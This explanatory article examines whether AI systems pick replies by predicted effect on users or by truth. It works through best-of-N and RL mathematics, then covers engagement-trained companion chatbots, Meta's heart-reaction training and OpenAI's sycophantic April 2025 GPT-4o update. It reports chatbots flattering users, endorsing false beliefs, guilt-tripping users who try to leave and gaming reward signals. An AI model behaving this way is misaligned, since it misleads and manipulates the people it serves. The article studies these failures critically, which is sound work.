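# Choosing AI replies by their predicted effect on the listener or by their truth

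## How a system picks one reply from several

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can lead to a different reply each time. Many AI systems use this variation by generating several candidate replies to a user's message, scoring each one, and sending only the one with the highest score.

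The score measures different things in different systems. Under effect-based selection, it is a forecast of what the reply will do to the listener, such as keep them chatting, please them, change their opinion, or get them to buy something. Under truth-based selection, it is an estimate of whether the reply is true. A correct and useful answer can do well on both. But when the two scores rank the replies differently, a system that selects by effect may send one that a truth-based system would have rejected. How often that happens depends on which reaction the score predicts, who is listening, and how strongly the system favors high-scoring replies.

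### Sampling and scoring

The usual procedure is called best-of-N, or reranking. The system draws a fixed number N of replies independently from the model, scores each one, and returns the reply with the highest score (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Early versions worked on problems with a known answer, where a program could grade each reply directly. Most conversations have no known answer, so the standard practice is to train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the score (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*).

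Reward models learn from records of how people reacted. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Each conversation ended in a chatbot reply, which the team labelled by what the user did next. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Under another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button to get a different version. A third rule used the star ratings that some users left. The team then modified GPT-2, a small language model, to output a single probability instead of the next word, and trained it to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.

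Nobody in this process judged whether a reply was correct. A reply gets the same label whether the person wrote back because it helped or because it alarmed them.

The other common source of training data is comparisons: a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply *y* to reply *y′* depends only on the gap between their scores *s*:

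$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(y) - s(y'))}}$$

A one-point gap between two replies' scores predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point gap predicts 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Best-of-N then uses only the order of the scores. Doubling all of them changes nothing. What the procedure does to a reply's chances therefore depends on how many of the model's other replies score lower, and Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the exact expression for scores without ties:

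$$P_N(y) = N \cdot P(y) \cdot F(y)^{N-1}$$

Here *P(y)* is the probability that the original model writes reply *y*, and *F(y)* is the share of its replies that score below *y*. With four candidates, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely as before, and one at the 50th becomes half as likely. A reply at the 10th percentile becomes 250 times less likely, because the system sends it only if the other three candidates score even lower.

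### Building the choice into the model

Best-of-N takes roughly N times as much computation as generating one reply. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores replies during training instead of each time a user sends a message. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In one such algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same message and the algorithm compares each reply's score with the group's average.

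Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, since training without one can make the model forget earlier skills or exploit flaws in the reward model. If the training succeeds completely, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

$$P(y) \cdot e^{s(y)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty. A large λ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the score dominate.

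This has the same form as the best-of-N expression, because both multiply the original probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proved that the two can match exactly. Best-of-N is the solution of an RL problem in which the score is the logarithm of the reply's quantile (its rank among the model's replies) and the penalty weight is 1/(N−1). They then trained Google's Gemma models so that a single draw imitates the best of N replies. They also showed that applying best-of-2 to a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten rounds correspond to best-of-1,024, which is more candidates than most services would pay to generate for every message.

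Dai and Du describe this kind of training as amortizing the selection, meaning that the developer does the search once, during training, instead of repeating it for every later reply. The two designs differ a good deal in how they can be inspected. A best-of-N system can record every candidate and its score, and an engineer can rerun the choice with a different score to see what users would have received. After RL, the model produces a single reply, with no other candidates to examine. Its preference for high-scoring replies is in its weights, and engineers can find it by comparing many replies from the trained model with many from the original.

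### Scores for reactions and scores for truth

The reaction that the score predicts, called the target reaction, is usually continued chatting, approval, belief change or action. Continued chatting is the easiest to measure, because it only requires checking the log for another message. People show approval through thumbs-up clicks, star ratings or choices between two replies. Measuring belief change requires asking people their opinion before and after the conversation. Action covers purchases, donations, signatures and votes. Companies can sometimes observe these directly, but researchers often have to ask about them.

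A truth score instead measures whether the reply is true of the world, so it should be the same whoever is listening. The evidence for it comes from redoing a calculation, running code or looking up a source. The score may come from a trained model and may be wrong, but the question it measures still has a right answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) draws a related distinction. A score meant to track correctness is badly specified if it favours wrong answers, whereas a score learned from people's preferences may be reproducing those preferences faithfully when it does so.

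Suppose a user shows a chatbot the business plan for a bakery. The plan assumes 40 orders a day at $25 each, 300 days a year, and puts yearly revenue at $3 million. The correct figure is $300,000. The user asks for an opinion, and the model writes four candidate replies. The scores in this table are invented.

| Candidate reply | Predicted approval | Probability of being true | Probability that the user ends up with the right belief |
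|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Praise for the numbers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| (b) Tactful correction | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| (c) Blunt correction | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| (d) True praise of the layout, silent on the error | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Selection by approval sends (a), and the user goes to the bank with a figure ten times too high. Selection by truth alone sends (d), and the user most likely does the same. Reply (d) wins on truth because it says so little: a compliment on the layout carries less risk of error than a statement about revenue. Neither rule corrects the user. (Whether a true reply that leaves someone misled also wrongs them is a moral question, which the numbers cannot settle.)

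A system that ranked replies by the last column would pick (b). Like approval, that column is a forecast of an effect on the listener, so a system that chooses replies by predicted reactions can still correct people. The number is hard to get because it requires an estimate of what is true and a measurement of what the user believes afterwards, and an ordinary chat log contains neither.

RL on the approval score would choose less sharply among the same four replies. If the original model wrote each of them equally often, the formula above with λ = 0.2 gives (a) 57 percent of the time, (d) 27, (b) 13 and (c) 3. With λ = 0.05, it gives (a) 95 percent of the time and the two corrections, (b) and (c), together less than once in 400 replies. A developer who later replaced the approval score with a better one would find hardly any corrections among the candidates.

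### How hard the selection pushes

Real models produce some types of reply often and others rarely, and drawing more candidates makes a rare type more likely to appear among them. Suppose that one draw in ten praises the bakery's wrong total, and that such praise always gets the highest predicted approval. A single draw then misleads the user 10 percent of the time. With no change in the model's arithmetic, best-of-N sends the false praise whenever at least one candidate contains it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34 percent for 4 candidates, 72 percent for 12 and 88 percent for 20.

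Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. For any property of a reply that one can put a number on, best-of-N changes its average by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *g* is the property, *U* is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question, and the covariance is over replies from the original model. Selection raises whatever goes along with high scores and lowers whatever goes along with low ones. It cannot raise a trait that the original model never shows, and the same paper derives a matching result for RL.

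A simpler formula follows if the effect scores and the truth scores of the candidates are jointly normal, that is, if each follows a bell curve and the two have a straight-line relationship with correlation *r*. Split a reply's truth score into the part that its effect score predicts and a remainder that has nothing to do with the effect score. Picking the highest effect score lifts the first part and leaves the remainder at its average of zero. The expected truth score of the reply that the system sends is therefore

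$$\mu_T + r \cdot \sigma_T \cdot m_N$$

where μ_T and σ_T are the mean and standard deviation of truth among the candidates, and *m_N* is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Statisticians have known the result for decades. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, states it as a lemma and credits David and Galambos.

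Suppose the truth score is factual accuracy, the share of a reply's checkable claims that are true. Suppose also that the candidates average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. These figures are also invented.

| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum (m_N) | Accuracy of the sent reply, r = −0.2 | Accuracy of the sent reply, r = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
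| 12 | 1.63 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76.3 | 83.7 |

The sign of *r* determines the direction of the shift, and it depends on the listeners and the subject, not on the selection procedure. An accountant reading the bakery plan would probably reward the correction, but a hopeful founder might not. The size of the shift grows slowly with N. Going from 4 candidates to 20 takes five times as much computation but does not quite double the shift.

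Choosing the best of four replies by a perfect truth score (*r* = 1) would raise accuracy by 10.3 points, five times the gain from choosing by an effect score that correlates with accuracy at *r* = +0.2. At a correlation this weak, the most pleasing candidate usually isn't the most accurate. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of extremes, the same candidate out of four came top on two measures 34.5 percent of the time when their correlation was 0.25, compared with 25 percent by chance. For this to happen half the time, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 with four candidates and about 0.85 with twenty.

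The shift is also hard to see in a single conversation. By the same lemma, if the correlation is 0.2 or −0.2, at least 96 percent of the original variance in accuracy remains after selection. A user who sees one reply cannot tell a two-point drop from ordinary variation between replies. The drop shows only in averages over many replies.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides some support for the normal model. The researchers sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, used a large reward model in place of human judges, and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. When they selected replies with the small models, the large model's scores rose much as they would if the scores were independent normal draws and the selection relied on noisy estimates of them. Their curve accounted for 97 to 99 percent of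 the variation, both with best-of-N and with RL-style reweighting. The large model scored preference, though, so the result supports the normal model but doesn't show how closely preference correlates with truth. The straight-line assumption is also weakest at the very top of the ranking, where a few replies may rank highly because of flaws in the score. This is one reason why more selection can eventually make the chosen replies worse.

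A second quantity measures how far selection has moved a system from its original model, whatever the direction. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a reply that the new system sends, divide its probability under the new system by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm, and average over all the replies that the new system sends. Zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-N,

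$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

with natural logarithms. The ceiling is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.57 for 12 and 2.05 for 20. Undoing the logarithm makes these easier to read: the replies that best-of-4 sends are on (geometric) average at most 1.9 times as likely as they were under the original model, and for best-of-20 at most 7.7 times.

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), though many papers have given it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two possible replies, each with probability one half. For this model, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice in N draws,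 as is normal for replies longer than a few words.

Developers watch the divergence because a small value implies that most of the original model's abilities remain, but it is a poor guide to honesty. In the case where one draw in ten praises the wrong total, best-of-4 more than triples the rate of false praise, yet the divergence never exceeds 0.64. The same limit applies to best-of-4 by a perfect truth score.

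## Chai: choosing the reply that keeps the user talking

The system that Irvine and colleagues described in 2023 used GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable. But companies that make companion chatbots rarely explain how they choose replies, whereas the Chai team published its labels, live tests and data.

The team first trained GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one that the GPT-2 reward model scored highest. The reward model's three kinds of training labels (writing back, not asking for a new reply, and star ratings) came from people using the app, so the team didn't need paid annotators.

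### Tests on live users

In each test, the team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with a reward model or the same chatbot without one, then compared the average length of their conversations over at least twelve hours. The abstract reports a gain of up to 70 percent, but the largest gain in the body of the paper is 54 percent, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The largest gain from a reward model alone was about 51 percent, using one trained on 12 million examples.

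More data helped more than a bigger reward model. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, and ten times as many parameters added 5.

Drawing more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9 percent when going from 4 to 8 and by 13.6 percent when going from 4 to 16. (The draft has an X where the margin of error for the second figure should be.) The second gain is about twice the first, close to the ratio of 1.9 expected if scores are normally distributed. But the team stayed with four. More candidates take more computation, and users disliked waiting. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0 percent, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6.1 percent, which would cancel most of the benefit of eight candidates.

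Star ratings were less useful as labels. Chai asked for them on 5 percent of replies, and 84 percent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent, but one that predicted whether it would get all four had no clear effect. This suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

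These averages leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages. Half of Chai's conversations ended within ten messages, but one in a thousand ran past 5,000, so the team excluded long conversations to keep a few of them from swinging the average. As a result, the figures for conversation length don't cover the heaviest use, where it would be most useful to know what effect the selection had. A reply that stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 300 would have lowered the measured average by removing that conversation from the count.

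### Longer conversations and returning users

Companies usually care more about retention, the share of new users who are still chatting some days after their first conversation. The team therefore tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention on day 30 |
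|---|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 without the reward models (an invented figure), about 112, 125 and 130 would have been active with the three models respectively.

All three labels retained more users than the plain chatbot, so choosing replies that prolong the conversation did not drive people away overall. But of the three, the label that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest users. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between 12.1 and 24.7 percent is clear. The order of the top two, at 24.7 and 30.3 percent, could easily be chance, especially with only one experiment.

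The team had assumed that captivating replies would produce both longer conversations and more return visits, and it did not explain why the two results differed. One possible reason is that asking for a new reply shows that the user rejected the last one, while a user may stop writing for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed. A reply can also draw another message by ending on a cliffhanger or annoying the user into answering, without giving the user a reason to come back. Still, requests for a new reply fell by about the same amount under all three reward models, so the second must have retained users in some way other than by sparing them replies they would reject.

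The best label also depends on what the company measures. If each active user held the same number of conversations, total chatting on day 30 would rise by roughly 39 percent under the first label, 29 percent under the second and 52 percent under both. The second label therefore ranks last on total chatting, although it ranked second on retention.

### Truth in a conversation with a fictional character

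The team did not measure the accuracy of the replies or the welfare of the users. Accuracy would be the wrong test for many Chai conversations anyway. A chatbot playing a pirate captain deceives nobody when it claims to have sunk three ships, and a truth filter that discarded the claim would spoil the game.

Truth matters again when a user relies on the story for something real, for example by asking a character who plays a doctor about an actual prescription. It also matters when a chatbot talks about itself, because a line like "I thought about you all day" may be part of the fiction or a false statement to a lonely person.

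This kind of talk can change what people believe. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking behavior included showing emotion and claiming lived experience. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and 5 points higher on actually being conscious, than people who had used the relationship-avoiding ones.

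### Companion chatbots since 2023

Chai continued to use best-of-N. In a June 2025 press release, the company credited a set of techniques that included it with more engaging conversations and better 30-day retention. The company also said its users spent 196 percent more time in its app than ChatGPT's users spent in ChatGPT.

Meta gave the same prediction a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main score came from annotators who compared replies and picked the more engaging one. Other models predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. The team judged these models unsuitable as direct scores for RL because they were prone to reward hacking. Such a model could predict well from the type of conversation, such as romantic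 role-play, instead of from the reply itself. Meta used these models only to help rank candidate replies, then used the top-ranked replies as training examples.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much they used them when they did). As at Chai, a larger gain in one measure did not necessarily mean a larger gain in the other. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2 percent and breadth by 4.5 percent, while version 14 raised depth by 11.2 percent and breadth by 8.8 percent.

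A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. The replies also used many more emojis. Meta's engineers now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Even a company that wants only engagement has to limit how hard it optimizes for predicted engagement.

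Nie and colleagues contrast their work with assistants, which users expect to be truthful, but they did run some standard exams. Version 7 scored 79.5 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 83.6 for the baseline Llama model, and 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, against 68.0. Training for engagement may not be the cause, because any heavy retraining for casual chat might have lowered the results, and the team had no comparison model trained in a similar way to raise a different score. Exams are also a poor measure of how often a character misinforms someone, and the main results include no measure of users' well-being.

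### Effects on users

The case for engagement as a target is that these products are entertainment. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, game designers tune levels to keep people playing, and adults are free to enjoy the result. CHAI AI (2026) describes its app in these terms and restricts it to people over 18, although when it announced plans for stronger age checks in March 2026, it still relied on app-store ratings and users' stated ages to enforce the limit. Someone who comes back after a month has also chosen the app over the others on their phone, which is some evidence that they get something out of it.

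*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, and the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming. With only 183 participants, the trial could have missed small harms or benefits. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

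The argument from choice is weaker when a reply works against a choice the user has just made. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, users on average stayed 16 seconds and sent another 0.23 messages. When the chatbot answered "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Guilt, pleading and pretended physical restraint also kept people longer, though not by as much. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

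The researchers wrote these farewells for the experiment, so no reward model chose them. But a reward model trained on such conversations to predict whether the user writes back would score the cliffhanger far above the polite goodbye. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. That would help explain why Chai's continuation label increased conversation length so much more than retention.

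The same researchers said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps and found manipulative replies in five of them, at an average rate of 37.4 percent. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, 13.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. Chai's low rate makes it harder to blame engagement-based selection for these replies, but without knowing how the other companies train their chatbots, we can't tell whether selection, character design or something else produced the difference.

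Retention has its own problem as a sign of value, because people can keep wanting something they like less and less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeping version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Over the month, the relationship-seeking style had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The trial varied conversational style, not a training target, but the shrinking advantage matters for companies that test replies over twelve hours or a week, when the novelty is still strong.

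Chatbots may also take time away from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through this loss of time with others, although among people who kept using chatbots, the direct links between earlier use and later well-being were close to zero. The effect may not be limited to companion chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they spent more time socializing.

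None of these studies randomly assigned people to use the same companion with or without engagement-based selection and then measured their well-being. Chai made that random assignment in 2023 but recorded only whether people kept chatting. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, found a growing number of correlations between design features and emotional harm, but little evidence that could establish a causal link across the population. It also found almost no independent safety testing of commercial chatbots that could settle the question.

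## Thumbs-up and heart reactions: training chatbots on users' approval

People open a companion app for company, but they usually ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI a question because they want a correct answer. Developers also want to know whether users liked the answer, so they let users click a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. A developer who trains an assistant on these clicks is training it to get users' approval. The main danger is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when a correction or criticism would serve them better. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained an assistant this way and released it.

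### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of giving hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that giving hearts makes people return, since someone who already likes the product may both leave hearts and come back.

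Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The team collected a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 as a reward model, which estimates the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. To test it, they scored replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found that each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced among real users. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it would probably help only with tone or style.

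The team then used this "love" score in RL, together with a helpfulness score learned from annotators' comparisons and a safety score. Each score had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and training pushed it toward the one that scored highest. The team trained three versions, with a weight on love of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

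| Weight on love | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to nearly 19 percent, and the calculation assumes that prompts are independent even though many users send several. The larger gain is well outside what chance would be likely to produce.

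The team reports helpfulness losses of 4 percent and 16 percent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between such scores matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the most heavily trained version implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. That is a real loss, but few users would notice it in one conversation.

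The rise in goodbyes was easier to see. People often leave a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. It answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting, and when a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. By contrast, a score that predicted whether users would send another message had made conversations longer at Chai.

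The goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts, though. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. If every added "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2 percent, but the team measured a 28 percent gain. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

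Han and colleagues suggested, but did not test, optimizing for love only among replies that already have a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the weighted scores. In a sum, a high enough love score can make up for a useless reply, but a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. For example, a goodbye would meet the minimum if the user is leaving, but not if the user has just said hello. This approach would protect accuracy only as far as the helpfulness score does, and that score also comes from annotators' preferences.

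### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the better-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down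 clicks in ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each look harmless can do this. Suppose the original model writes a frank reply and a flattering one equally often, the primary signal favors the frank one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. With the RL formula given earlier and λ = 0.1, the model flatters about 0.25 percent of the time after one change, 12 percent after two, and 88 percent after all three.

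Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

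The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured users' approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such tests. The testers' impressions were one of the few checks that did not depend on users' reactions.

Return visits also mattered, according to press reports. Four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes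 in tone and style.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows from its own records which signal it added, what its tests showed and when it withdrew the model, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it thought that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen cases where information stored in memory about a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the results, but OpenAI did not report doing this. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of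 the change came from the thumbs signal, though the case does show that a model can please users in tests while becoming more sycophantic.

### Why approval drifts from truth

Users often cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with assistants that had previously been either helpful or unhelpful. When participants received feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time, significantly more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the unhelpful one persuaded them 48 percent of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule rarely learns whether the answer was correct before rating it.

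Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. They gave one much less often than average when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted. Many of those users said in the same conversation that they regretted it.

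People who knew that something had gone wrong rated the conversation lower, while people who had come to believe something false did not. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used expressed regret as one of the signs to identify the second group. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

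Clicks also come too early, since a user can approve of a draft message in seconds but may need days to find out how the recipient took it. Nie and colleagues at Meta found that, within a conversation, users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question. A reward model trained on those clicks favors a long answer over a question, even when the chatbot needs more information to answer correctly. The researchers also found that users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, much as they had with hearts.

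### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

People also like agreement for its own sake, although studies disagree on how much. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with 33 percent in an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

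Neither result shows that people prefer wrong answers, because agreement is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by labelling whether users' claims were valid. They examined three datasets of human choices between replies. In HH-RLHF, paid workers imagined that they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on replies to their own messages. Community Alignment gathered choices from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

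| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is for agreement with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena's votes most resemble clicks in a live product, because its users judge replies to their own messages, and these users favored agreement most on moral claims that deserved a challenge. They also favored agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while HH-RLHF showed the opposite.

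A weak preference for agreeable replies can have a large effect after training. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply won 28.4 percent of all comparisons and lost 19.8 percent; in the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. Without these ties, the more agreeable reply won 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.36 in Bradley–Terry score. If a reward model learned exactly this gap, fully successful RL with λ = 0.2 would raise the probability of the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies about sixfold relative to the other. Data full of valid claims can also add to the problem, because a model may learn from them that agreement earns reward and then agree with invalid claims too, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

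In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with its default instructions, with an instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four versions scored between 53 and 54 percent on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect answer, the version told to be accurate ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the default, 44.7 percent for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

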